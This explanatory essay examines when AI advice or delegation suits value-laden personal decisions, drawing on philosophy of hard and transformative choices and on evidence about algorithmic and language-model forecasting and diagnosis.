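# When it is unwise to let AI make value-laden decisions for a person

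## What is handed over when a machine advises or decides

People ask chatbots whether to take a job, leave a partner, remortgage a house or go ahead with an operation. Some software will also act on the answer by sending the email or paying the deposit. Much of this help concerns facts, but some concerns value-laden choices, which facts alone do not settle because they depend on how much different outcomes matter. Many of these choices also involve affected people, meaning those other than the user who gain or lose by the decision. Whether it is wise to let a machine advise on such a choice, or make it, depends on what the person hands over and whether anyone could tell if the machine got it wrong.

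Asking chatbots for personal advice is no longer rare. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which 27% of American adults who use the internet turned to chatbots for some social or personal purpose, a category that includes entertainment. Of that group, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters such as relationships, friendships or life choices in the previous six months, which is about one in ten of all American adults who use the internet.

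In an invented case, Ana, 48, is offered a better job in another city. Her father, 79, lives near her and needs help every week. She asks a chatbot, "Should I take it?" Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts this sort of question as a request for personal guidance rather than general information.

### From information to action

Long before today's chatbots, according to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for people operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later sorted automation by function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. Ana could use a machine for any of these. It could look up rents and train times in the new city, work out what the new salary leaves after rent and regular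 trips home, recommend that she accept the offer, or, with access to her email, accept it for her.

The step from analysis to recommendation is easy to miss on a screen, since both arrive as paragraphs in the same chat window. But the question has changed. Rents and train times are matters of fact, whereas "accept" is a verdict on what her career is worth against her time with her father. (The line is not perfectly clean even at the start. A search that covers salaries and leaves out the price of home care has already tilted the result.)

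In *decision support*, a system supplies forecasts, options or recommendations and a person makes the decision, as when a satnav shows three routes and the driver picks one. *Deference* means adopting a system's recommendation because the system gave it, without weighing its reasons. A driver who follows the top route every morning and no longer looks at the other two is deferring. *Delegation* goes further, in that the person lets a system make or carry out a choice without deciding it themselves, as when a shopper lets a grocery app pick substitutes for whatever has run out.

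Support and deference can look identical from outside, because the difference lies in what the person does with the recommendation over the next minute or week. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "AI delegation" for something that is mostly deference in this sense, in which a person takes an AI's recommendation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison of alternatives or reduced deliberation. They say the evidence cannot yet show how widespread this is, because most of the studies they review measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on the advice. The survey figure above has the same limit, since about one internet user in ten has asked a chatbot for advice but nobody knows how many of them followed it.

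It can be reasonable to defer to a machine, as when a driver trusts a satnav about congestion, because its predictions are tested against real traffic every day. Whether the same driver should defer to software about where to live is a separate question, and most of what follows explains why.

Delegation usually involves an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions for a user, such as buying, booking or sending messages. The industry uses the term more loosely, and in *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition. OpenAI's definition emphasizes independence in getting a user's tasks done, while Anthropic's emphasizes that a language model directs its own process and tool use. This ambiguity causes practical problems, because a user who is unsure what an agent may do is also unsure when to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues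 in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over.

A more useful question for the person at the keyboard is what role is left for them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as how far designers mean an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they grade it by five roles that the user can take. A family booking a holiday would meet them roughly like this:

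| Level | User's role | How the work divides | Booking the holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | The parents choose dates and hotel; the agent looks up prices when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and both carry out steps | The agent drafts an itinerary; the parents edit it and book the flights |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent plans the trip and asks whether a pool matters more than a short flight |
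| 4 | Approver | The agent acts, but needs a go-ahead in specified risky situations | The agent books everything except the non-refundable deposit, for which it asks |
| 5 | Observer | The agent acts and the user can only monitor | The parents read the confirmation emails |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent may still have to ask before each step, so greater capability alone doesn't justify more autonomy. They also leave open, even for level 1, how an agent can reliably detect that a step depends on the user's preferences, so that it pauses there. Suppose the parents tell a level 4 agent to ask before spending more than £500. It may book a cheap 5 a.m. flight without asking, even though the grandmother travelling with them might have objected to the early departure.

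Delegation also raises the question of who answers for the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes delegation as more than splitting up a task, because it also assigns authority and responsibility, and so involves accountability for outcomes. This more or less works between people. A client can sue a solicitor who botches a house sale, for example. But Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that a decision handed to a language model may come with no professional responsibility, liability or recourse. If Ana's agent uses the authority she gave it to accept the job, most of the accountability stays with Ana, who has to explain the move to her father.

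### Forecasts and values

Decision theory has a standard way of writing down what goes into a choice. For each option, list the outcomes it might lead to, estimate how probable each one is, judge how good or bad each would be, multiply the two numbers for each outcome, and add up the results:

$$EV(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \times V(o)$$

Here *a* is an option and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. *P(o | a)* is the probability of that outcome if the person takes the option, and *V(o)* is the outcome's value to that person. The sum over all outcomes is the option's *expected value*, and the rule is to take the option with the highest expected value.

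The right choice depends on both the forecast and the person's values. Suppose a man can catch the eight o'clock train, which always gets him there on time, or the nine o'clock, which gives him an extra hour in bed but arrives too late one day in ten. He values the extra hour at 5 units, and the eight o'clock counts as zero. If he is meeting a friend for lunch, and being late would be a loss of 10 units, the nine o'clock is worth 5 − (0.1 × 10) = 4, so he should stay in bed. If he is going to his sister's wedding, and missing the ceremony would be a loss of 200, the nine o'clock is worth 5 − (0.1 × 200) = −15, so he should get up, even though the forecast is the same. If the railway then improves so that the nine o'clock is late only one day in a hundred, it is worth 5 − (0.01 × 200) = 3 on the wedding day, and he should stay in bed even though his values haven't changed.

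So a decision needs both inputs. The 0.1 comes from the railway's punctuality record, and anyone who doubts it can check by counting trains. The man has to supply the 200 himself, because no record contains it. If he simply asks a chatbot which train to catch, the recommendation depends on some figure used in place of his, even if that figure never appears on the screen. His sister also has a stake in the decision, but her disappointment affects the result only through the weight that he or the chatbot gives it.

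Tomašev and colleagues make a similar distinction when they list the features of a task that should determine how people delegate it. One is verifiability, or how much difficulty and expense is involved in confirming that the result is right. Another is subjectivity, or how far success depends on preference rather than objective fact. Their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which typically needs a human to specify the values and give feedback over several rounds. A logo is a forgiving case, though, because the client can reject a draft, while Ana cannot see the next five years in advance.

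### The argument and its premises

*The hidden risk of letting AI decide* (Árvai, 2024) argues that AI takes away people's practice in making decisions by giving them answers "stripped of context and deliberation". Joe Árvai, a psychologist at the University of Southern California who studies how people make decisions, describes a thoughtful decision in three steps. A person first works out what the problem is and looks for information that fills gaps and challenges their assumptions. Next, they honestly rate several options against the trade-offs they are willing to make. Finally, they hold off on deciding until that work is done. In his view, none of this is difficult, but it takes practice. He also describes a feedback loop in which developers train AI on decisions that people made under bias and social pressure. Because people like having decisions made for them, they accept the results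 and move on, and neither side ends up wiser.

The essay is an argument from experience and reports no measurements of its own. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, writing two years later, describe a related loop in which AI-shaped behaviour becomes training data for later AI, and they call its long-run consequences unknown. Árvai's point about practice applies more strongly to some uses than to others. A person who asks a chatbot for four options and the case against each is getting help with Árvai's second step, whereas someone who asks for the answer is skipping that step.

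He concedes that AI will probably help in cybersecurity, health care and finance, where people need to analyse masses of data quickly, but holds that most everyday decisions don't require this. This distinction sorts decisions by field, which is a poor guide to whether they involve values. In health care, for example, predicting how a tumour will respond to a drug takes data, but whether a few more months are worth the side effects is a question for the patient.

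Árvai's complaint is about what happens to the person, who loses a skill. A separate argument concerns the quality of the advice itself, and it would hold even for someone whose skills were in perfect order:

1. The best choice depends on two inputs, forecasts and values.
2. People can check forecasts against outcomes, but a person's values have no comparable outside check.
3. Affected people seldom have a voice in the conversation that produces the advice.
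4. Therefore machine advice is weakest where values and affected people decide the matter.

The first three lines are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Each premise is open to question, and the following sections test all three.

Premise 1 assumes that a best choice exists. That is doubtful for what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, the subject of Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*.

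Premise 2 overstates how well forecasts can be checked and perhaps understates how well value judgments can be. A forecast about one man's health has a single outcome, which cannot show whether the stated probability was right. Only the forecaster's record over many similar cases can show that, and it is not obvious that anyone keeps such a record for a chatbot answering questions about family life. Researchers can partly check a system's value judgments by comparing its guess about what a person would choose with what the person does choose, but a match does not show that the choice was good. Later regret does not settle that question either, because regret is another value judgment, made by someone whom the decision may have changed.

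As for premise 3, Ana can describe her father, and a chatbot can ask about him. But the chatbot still has only her account, typed on a particular evening while she had a job offer. How much that distorts the advice is an empirical question.

Advice that nobody can check may still be good, but a user has less reason to rely on it, and its errors can go unnoticed. "Weakest" here is relative to machine advice about other things, not to advice from a tired relative or to no advice at all. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can improve poor decisions, suggest alternatives that a person would never have considered, and reach people who cannot find or afford a professional. They also ask what baseline any judgement of harm assumes, and the answer will differ between a user who has a good doctor and a patient sister and a user who has neither.

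## Deciding whether the choice has an answer a machine could find

Before asking how good a machine's recommendation is, a person can ask whether the decision has a best option at all. Some decisions have one that could be found with enough information. Others may have no best option, in which case a chatbot that names one has not discovered it. Two obvious shortcuts for telling these decisions apart fail.

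The stakes of a decision don't show whether it has a correct answer that a machine could find. Atay Kozlovski, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, rejects the rule that people should leave small matters to machines and keep high-stakes decisions for themselves. In his Tech Policy Press essay, he points out that people already let software trade stocks, drive cars and decide on bank loans. That habit alone would not prove much, but a loan decision depends largely on whether the borrower will repay, which the lender eventually finds out. Small decisions, meanwhile, can lack a correct answer. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Ethiopia, which matters little over a lifetime but may have no correct answer, whereas marrying the person one loves is a huge decision and often an easy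 one. High stakes are still a good reason to check a machine's work, because mistakes do more harm.

Kozlovski rejects the other shortcut, which is to keep personal decisions and hand impersonal ones to AI. If one job would suit someone best and software could identify it, he argues, it would be absurd to ignore the answer just because the question was personal. And some impersonal questions seem to have no objective answer, such as whether a health service should give scarce treatment to the patients who are worst off or to those who would benefit most. He concludes that what matters is the structure of the choice, meaning how the options compare given the values at stake.

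### Neither better, worse nor equal

The account of that structure comes mainly from Ruth Chang, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, starts from a common predicament: one option is better in some ways, the other is better in other ways, and neither seems at least as good overall. It is natural to assume that if two things can be compared at all, one must be better or they must be equal. That is true of weights and lengths. Chang denies that it is true of values, and her main argument is the *small-improvement argument*. Kozlovski applies it to someone choosing between work as an accountant and work as a musician, where only financial security and artistic pleasure matter:

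1. The accounting job is neither better nor worse than the musician's job.
2. The same accounting job with another $500 a year is better than the original accounting job.
3. The better-paid accounting job is still not better than the musician's job.
4. If the original two jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other, so the extra $500 would make accounting the better choice. It doesn't, so the two jobs were not equally good.
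5. The accounting job is therefore neither better than, worse than nor equal to the musician's job.

The same argument can be put in numbers. Let *A* be the accounting job, *A⁺* the better-paid version and *M* the musician's job, and suppose that each has a value *V*. Equality would give

$$V(A^{+}) > V(A) = V(M)$$

and so *V(A⁺) > V(M)*, which contradicts the judgment that the better-paid job is not better than the musician's. Since any two numbers are either equal or unequal, no assignment of numbers fits all the judgments in the list. An expected-value calculation needs such numbers. The man choosing a train could say that missing the wedding was worth −200 to him, but this person has no figures to supply that would reflect what they think.

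The $500 can look like a trick because it is so small. Chang addresses this worry with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie where only taste matters. If a dollop of cream on the pie makes too little difference to notice, a second dollop and some cinnamon can make the pie clearly better than it was, yet it may still not beat the sorbet. A large enough improvement will settle most choices. Kozlovski grants that a highly paid music job would, and so would an accounting job that took ten hours a week.

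So far the argument has only ruled out three relations. Chang adds a fourth, *parity*, and says the options in a hard choice are *on a par*. She defines parity by whether the difference between two options favours one of them and whether the size of that difference is greater than zero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size more than zero? | Rational response |
|---|---|---|---|
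| One is better | Yes | Yes | Choose the better one |
| Equally good | No | No | Pick either |
| On a par | No | Yes | Commit to one, or drift into one |

A bowl of sorbet and a slice of pie taste very different, so they aren't equal in value, but neither is better, which puts them on a par. A generous slice of pie is still better than a thimbleful of sorbet, because those two are too far apart in value to be on a par.

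Goodman points out that parity also does not carry over from one pair of options to the next. The better-paid accounting job is on a par with the musician's job, and the musician's job is on a par with the original accounting job, but the better-paid accounting job is plainly better than the original. Software that treated parity as a tie would give all three jobs the same score, which would not reflect the extra $500.

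The argument works only if people's judgments about the jobs are correct. *Hard Choices* cites empirical work by Messerli and Reuter suggesting that people do make such judgments, but those judgments could be mistaken. Someone who was simply unsure how much they would enjoy either career might also say that $500 made no difference.

### Other explanations, and what they imply for delegation

That last possibility is the *ignorance* explanation, in which either one job is better or the two are equal, but the person doesn't know which is true. Goodman's test is to imagine knowing everything relevant and ask whether the choice would still be difficult. A choice between two shares would not be, since anyone who knew that one would return twice as much would buy it. People can also be ignorant about values, as when a donor doesn't know whether saving a child's life matters more than protecting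 the oceans. If ignorance is the only reason a choice is hard, the choice has an answer, and a machine with better information might find it.

Chang replies that some choices stay hard even when the chooser has all the relevant information. A diner who has tasted both desserts is the authority on which tastes better to her at that moment, and she may find that neither does. Nobody has that kind of authority about careers, so Chang appeals to practical certainty. A man on his way to work can be sure enough, without going back to check, that he turned off the kitchen light, and she thinks he can be sure in the same way that neither of two jobs is better. The step from desserts to careers is probably the weakest part of her case, because someone choosing between accountancy and music is guessing about decades of working life. Chang grants that people facing hard choices are usually also ignorant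 of something.

Other philosophers, including John Broome, explain these cases by *vagueness*. "Better career" might work like "tall", which clearly fits some people, clearly doesn't fit others, and has borderline cases in between. If so, a person may settle the matter by making the meaning more precise, and it doesn't matter which way. Chang thinks this counts against the explanation, because real hard choices don't feel as if an arbitrary ruling could resolve them. She gives the view little space in *Hard Choices* and admits that others find it more promising.

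Joseph Raz holds that the options in such cases are *incomparable*, meaning they have no overall ranking, even a rough one. He says choosing can still be rational, because wanting the pear makes it rational to take it over an incomparable banana. Chang objects that if wanting the pear was relevant all along, Raz has counted it twice, and if it wasn't, he has replaced the original choice with a different one. She argues that a person choosing between true incomparables can only "plump", or select without guidance from reasons.

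The similar word *incommensurable* causes confusion here. It means that two values share no unit of measurement, but a choice between such values can still be easy. As Goodman notes, nobody can say how many evenings of television equal falling in love, yet few people would struggle to choose between them.

These explanations have different consequences for a machine that decides. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, allows that under uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, how the options compare doesn't forbid flipping a coin, so a machine could flip it. Under uncertainty, though, it would usually make sense to find out more first. She holds that under parity, how the options compare never permits a coin flip. Philosophers haven't agreed on which explanation is right, but someone weighing a job offer doesn't need to settle that first. Only uncertainty leaves a best option for a machine to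 discover. If the explanation is vagueness, incomparability or parity, a chatbot that replies "accountancy is the better choice for you" is claiming more than is true, however much data it has.

### Committing and drifting

If two options are on a par, the reasons a person started with, such as salary or hours, don't settle the choice. Chang calls these *given reasons*. She thinks that people can then create *will-based reasons* by *committing*, which means putting themselves behind some feature of an option. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes someone torn between becoming a physician to help others and becoming a philosopher to pursue truth. If she resolves to be a person who takes responsibility for other people's well-being, she gains a reason to study medicine.

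This view is open to a version of Chang's own objection to Raz, since a new reason also seems to change the choice the person started with. She would presumably reply that parity, unlike incomparability, is a verdict that reasons support, so a person who then commits is still reasoning. It is disputable whether that reply is enough, but the view at least doesn't allow a person to commit to just anything, because will-based reasons come in only after the given reasons have failed to decide.

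The alternative is *drifting*, in which a person deliberately takes an option without standing behind any feature of it. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* gives Chang's example of a woman who is with Harry but has not committed to a life with him. For her, Harry is on a par with Tom or Dick, but committing to him would make him the best person for her to be with. On the podcast Then Do Better, Chang treats drifting as acceptable for a while, because people can learn what they could stand behind by trying an option. Goodman is much harsher, citing the drifting murderer in Camus's *The Stranger* and Hannah Arendt on those who went along with the Nazis. These comparisons seem too harsh for someone who took the accounting job because it came up first.

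Both responses create a problem for software that learns from what people do. Villiger takes a person for whom tennis and football are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will choose it again next time, as though she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis, she may play football next time, as though she were indifferent. So her choices don't reveal that she faced a hard choice in either case. Goodman applies the point to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's values from their choices by assuming that they choose to maximise those values. He adds that preferences often form while someone is choosing. Behavioural researchers find that people can rank the same options differently when asked to price them than when asked to choose between them, which makes it doubtful that they had a settled preference beforehand.

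Software can therefore treat a hard choice as an easy one and never raise the question with the user. Villiger suggests that designers program a system to flag possible parity when the values at stake differ in kind, neither dominates, and several explanations fit the data equally well, but he doesn't build or test such a system. A chatbot has an advantage over a system that records only purchases and clicks because its user can tell it "I could have gone either way", though she has to realise this and think to mention it.

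### Outcomes that only living can teach

The idea of parity depends on people being able to judge what each option is worth. In some decisions they can't, and Villiger calls these transformative choices, as distinct from easy and hard ones. He asks what an ideal AI could add to each kind. He assumes that this AI is unbiased and draws correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so the limits he finds would remain even if the models improved.

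An *easy* choice is one in which the person could in principle rank the options, though doing so may take a lot of work. With such choices, AI saves time and improves accuracy. A weather forecast is a better guide to whether to take an umbrella than a glance at the sky, and a streaming service's recommendation spares the viewer a search that would take more time than a slightly better film is worth. However, Villiger cites Sharadin's point that a recommender can become more accurate by changing the viewer's taste to fit its predictions, because people tend to like things more as they see more of them.

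A *transformative choice* has an outcome that a person cannot value beforehand, because they can learn what it is like only by living it and it may change what they value. The idea comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose best-known example is having a first child. As Villiger presents her argument, the expected-value calculation has two problems here. The epistemic problem is that people who have never been parents do not know what being one will be like for them, so they cannot supply the value of that outcome. The personal problem is that parenthood may change what they value, so that someone who loved going out comes to prefer an evening at home with the family. Decision theory has no agreed rule for weighing present preferences against later ones. The calculation therefore cannot start even with an excellent forecast, which is why Paul holds that standard decision theory cannot show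 either having a child or remaining childless to be rational.

Several philosophers have argued that people can still choose rationally here, and one proposal is to rely on testimony. A couple could talk to parents and read studies of parenthood and life satisfaction, then estimate the value of having a child from what they learn. A machine could draw on far more testimony than any person could collect, but Villiger objects that the data don't contain the value the couple are trying to estimate.

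The difficulty lies in how utility scales work. Like Celsius and Fahrenheit, they have no natural zero and no natural unit, so a figure from one person's scale means nothing on another's until somebody knows how to convert it. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child, and her sister, a mother, puts the value of motherhood at 80. The conversion would have the form

$$u_{\text{woman}} = a \times u_{\text{sister}} + b, \qquad a > 0$$

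with two unknowns, *a* and *b*, so it takes two known matches between the scales to fix them. If somebody could establish that the sister's 20 means as much as the woman's 15, and the sister's −40 as much as the woman's −15, then *a* would be 0.5 and *b* would be 5. The sister's 80 would become 45. Villiger argues that such anchor points seem not to exist. It isn't enough that both sisters have been on the same holiday, because one of them may have enjoyed it more.

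Verbal ratings avoid the conversion. A dataset might record parents' answers on a seven-point scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", and a model could then predict how someone with a given profile would answer. Villiger objects that the steps between the seven points may not be the same size, that people may mean different things by the same words, and that how much someone likes an outcome is only part of its value.

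Villiger's objections show that ratings are imprecise, but imprecise ratings can still be useful. He accepts that ordinary people can choose rationally even with a fair amount of approximation and mistaken belief. If nearly everyone resembling a patient regretted an operation, the patient would be foolish to ignore that because the points on the seven-point scale were unevenly spaced. Imprecision matters most when reports are mixed, as they probably will be for many people deciding whether to have children.

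Paul also objects to deciding on population data even when the predictions are accurate. Someone who does so is guided by the values of an average member of the population, not their own. They are also cut off from the person they may become, since figures cannot make that future self familiar. Villiger considers whether more personal data would help, taking as an example a proposed tool that would infer a patient's wishes partly from their emails and social media posts. He argues that using the baby videos a woman watches to predict that she will value parenthood relies on a generalisation about other people, while using only patterns in her own past leaves out parenthood, which she has never experienced. He is equally doubtful about a "digital twin", a model trained on her data and then altered to simulate her as a mother, because she could talk to an actual mother who used to be much like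 her.

Villiger also considers whether it matters whose values a prediction comes from if the prediction is right. Even if a machine correctly predicted how much the woman would value motherhood and how it would change her, she would still have to decide how much weight to give her present self and her later self, which is a question about values that can't be answered by prediction.

### Where the philosophers would draw the line

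Goodman draws the strictest conclusion, that AI decision-making has a hard limit that more data won't remove. Engineers train machine-learning systems with an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to a single number so that the system can rank results. Under parity, no such number exists. His example is software that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three basic conditions behind them generally can't all be met at once. People therefore have to commit to one definition before the software can apply it.

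Incompatible definitions of fairness force a trade-off, but one of them could still be better than the rest. To show that they are on a par, Goodman also needs the claim that fairness is a concept with no single correct use. His argument applies better to a system that ranks options by score than to a chatbot, which can write that neither job is better even though its training involved scores. Goodman doesn't test whether chatbots do this at the right moments.

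Kozlovski says it would be easy to write an algorithm that told people what to do in hard choices, but he objects that people who used it would give up their power to shape who they are. He compares people making ordinary decisions to detectives looking for the best answer, and people making hard choices to authors. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025), he argues that hard choices also pose a problem for a common standard for keeping people in control of AI, which requires a system to respond to human reasons. When those reasons don't settle the matter, the system has no definite instruction to follow.

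How much agency someone loses must depend on how often they hand over such choices. A couple who let an app pick Italy haven't lost much. Chang described the cumulative effect in *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the student newspaper Cherwell. When the interviewer suggested that machines would go wrong only in hard cases, she asked him to think of well-meaning parents who decide their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices need be bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted.

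Even so, Chang accepts in *Human in the Loop!* that machines will decide for people, because banking and social media algorithms already do, and she doubts that any government could stop it. She doesn't ask for a ban, but she does require that designers build machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a person when one arises. She told Cherwell that the change would be expensive and that present systems force a ranking where there is none. A UK government grant funds her research on such a design, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

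Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, doubts that this remedy is enough. He argues that agents built to optimise several objectives are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options, and that in many settings keeping a human in the loop doesn't solve the resulting problems. An agent that can't recognise a hard choice won't be prompted to ask about it, so for now the user has to recognise it.

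Villiger finds a role for AI that Goodman's and Kozlovski's arguments don't rule out. Someone choosing between medicine and philosophy might talk the options through with a chatbot and arrive at a new reason of her own. Or the chatbot might produce a consideration that hadn't occurred to her, such as wanting to pursue truth whether or not it is useful, and she might recognise it as something she cares about and adopt it. Villiger thinks it would be inappropriate for her to ask ChatGPT what to do and simply commit to its answer, because in his view a language model produces text, and text becomes a reason only when a person takes it up as one. He is more permissive than Chang about drifting. He says a person who would rather not choose can use the AI as a coin toss, whereas Chang says the relation between the options never permits this.

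Even the person choosing can find it hard to tell whether they have adopted a reason or deferred to a recommendation. A student who reads a chatbot's three fluent paragraphs in favour of medicine may feel that she has discovered something about herself. A rough check is whether she can explain the reason in her own words a week later and still cares about it when the chatbot argues for philosophy.

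Robbins (2025), in *What machines shouldn't do*, would restrict machines further, arguing that people should not delegate evaluations to them at all. His case doesn't depend on parity. He argues that nobody can measure how well a machine evaluates, that machines lack the moral agency evaluating requires, and that they should not be in a position to change human values. He adds that people judge an evaluation by the considerations behind it, which contemporary AI cannot provide.

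An earlier version, *Meaningful human control over opaque machines* (Robbins, 2020), distinguishes labels by how much judgment they contain. Software analyzing a camera image might label a man "solitary", which is a description. "Suspicious" mixes description with judgment, and "bad" is almost pure judgment. Robbins would have the machine report "loitering" and "solitary" and let a person decide whether that makes the man suspicious.

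The rule is clear, but probably too broad. It would stop a chatbot from telling someone that a ruinous loan was a bad idea, though hardly anyone who understood the terms would disagree. It also assumes that descriptions are neutral, but "loitering" already suggests wrongdoing. Chatbots now give reasons for their verdicts, so his complaint about missing considerations has become a question of whether those reasons produced the verdict. His point about measurement holds up better. If no outcome could show that "take the job" was the wrong advice, a chatbot's good record on other questions is little reason to trust that advice.

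### Sorting a decision

A person can place a decision with a few questions, and it helps to ask them in this order:

1. Would one option clearly win if I knew all the facts that I could reasonably find out? If so, the choice is easy in Villiger's sense, and a machine can help to find them.
2. With those facts in hand, would a modest improvement to one option settle it? If it would, the options were close to equal. If it wouldn't, and no missing fact explains why, the choice is probably hard.
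3. Does either option lead to something I have never lived through and cannot imagine well, or something likely to change what I care about? If so, at least part of the choice is transformative.

The facts come first because parity and ignorance can produce the same result on the small-improvement test. Ana, the 48-year-old with a job offer in another city and a father who needs help every week, might find that another £500 a year leaves her just as torn. Her options could be on a par, or she could have no idea what home care costs, in which case £500 is small compared with her uncertainty.

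So she begins with what she can find out. A chatbot can help her compare rents, train times and the price of a carer, and can suggest that she ask the employer about working from home on Mondays and Fridays. Her father can tell her how he would feel about a carer. If the employer agrees and he is happy with the arrangement, the decision may turn out to be easy.

Suppose the employer refuses. Ana now knows the costs, and she tries the test from both sides. Another £500 a year doesn't make her want to go, and a neighbour's offer to do her father's shopping doesn't make her want to stay. She has reason to think the choice is hard, and if it is, "accept the offer" on her screen wouldn't show which option is better. She could still ask for the considerations on each side and see whether she recognises one as hers. An extra £10,000, unlike £500, might pay for a carer on several mornings a week,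 which would change her options.

The move is probably not transformative if she has changed cities before. Staying might be, if her father's health fails and weekly help turns into full-time care, which she has never given. A chatbot can estimate how likely that is for a man of 79 and summarise what other carers report. Neither the chatbot nor a friend who has nursed a parent can tell her what those years would be worth to her, though the friend can describe what it was like for her.

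## Separating the forecast from the weighing of values

Even if only Ana can say how much her father's decline would matter to her, a machine might estimate its likelihood more accurately than she can. There is a serious case for deferring to the machine on such forecasts, because people's own forecasts are often worse, and people can easily make a good forecast less accurate by adjusting it.

### The record on checkable forecasts

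In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of using a file of facts about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a prisoner on parole will reoffend. In the *clinical* method, an expert reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and makes a judgment. In the *mechanical* method, a formula combines the same facts by fixed rules. In 1996, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and reported that the mechanical method almost always did as well as the experts or better.

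Four years later, Grove, Zald and colleagues measured the gap in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical ones, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the formula had no large advantage. But even when the two are equally accurate, the formula is preferable because it costs less than an expert.

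The usual explanation is that people are good at gathering information and less good at combining it. A parole officer may notice things that no form asks about, but weigh them differently from one day to the next. Meehl allowed an exception. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer knows that he has just broken his leg, the observer should ignore the formula. The exception is hard to use well, because an expert who is free to overrule the formula has to distinguish facts as decisive as the broken leg from hunches.

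Meehl's formulas were simple equations, but researchers now compare language models with professionals, often on diagnosis because there is usually a right answer. Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published one comparison in *Science* in April 2026, using OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024. According to Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study*, the model and the doctors received the same records for 76 emergency patients. At triage, when little is known, the model got the diagnosis right 67% of the time and the doctors 50–55%. With fuller records, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70–79%.

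With 76 patients, the gap between the model and the doctors' better result was about nine people at triage and about two with fuller records. The grading looks sound, since in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the study, two other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which came from a machine. That version also tested how well an early release of o1 estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result, and o1 did about as well as the older GPT-4. An expected-value calculation requires these probabilities, and a model can get better at naming an illness without getting better at estimating how likely it is.

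Microsoft reported a wider gap in October 2026. According to *顶刊给“AI医生”正名*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), Microsoft's MAI-DxO system correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, against about 36% for doctors who were allowed to look things up. In the system, one model plays five doctors, one of whom argues against whatever diagnosis the others favour. One patient kept falling, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone ordered tests for nerve disorders and never found the cause. The five-doctor panel connected the patient's bleeding gums with an old gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, and ordered a vitamin C test that confirmed scurvy.

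The doctors in that comparison were generalists (Revell, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, 2026), and a generalist would send many such patients to a specialist. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that the study was peer-reviewed but took place under controlled simulation conditions. The emergency study used real records, but only as text. One of that study's researchers, Adam Rodman, is quoted in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) as doubting that the model would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. These limits are good reasons for care about replacing doctors, but weaker reasons for a patient to ignore a second opinion from a machine.

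Forecasts about events are harder than diagnoses, since the answer doesn't exist yet. Researchers usually grade them with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast for an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 could not significantly beat that strategy in a 2023 test. On a later benchmark, the best models scored about 0.122 even when they could see the crowd's forecast. The general public scored 0.121, and superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.096. The gap between models and strong human forecasts has since narrowed. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), the leading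 agents matched the consensus of prediction markets when they could search a collection of documents, but every model fell short of it without search.

The benchmark questions concern public events with plenty of written evidence, and someone scored the answers. A chatbot's off-hand "about 40%" has not been tested in this way. Ana would do better to ask the chatbot for published figures on people of her father's age and condition, and to check that those figures exist, than to ask for its own estimate.

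### What happens when a person keeps the final say

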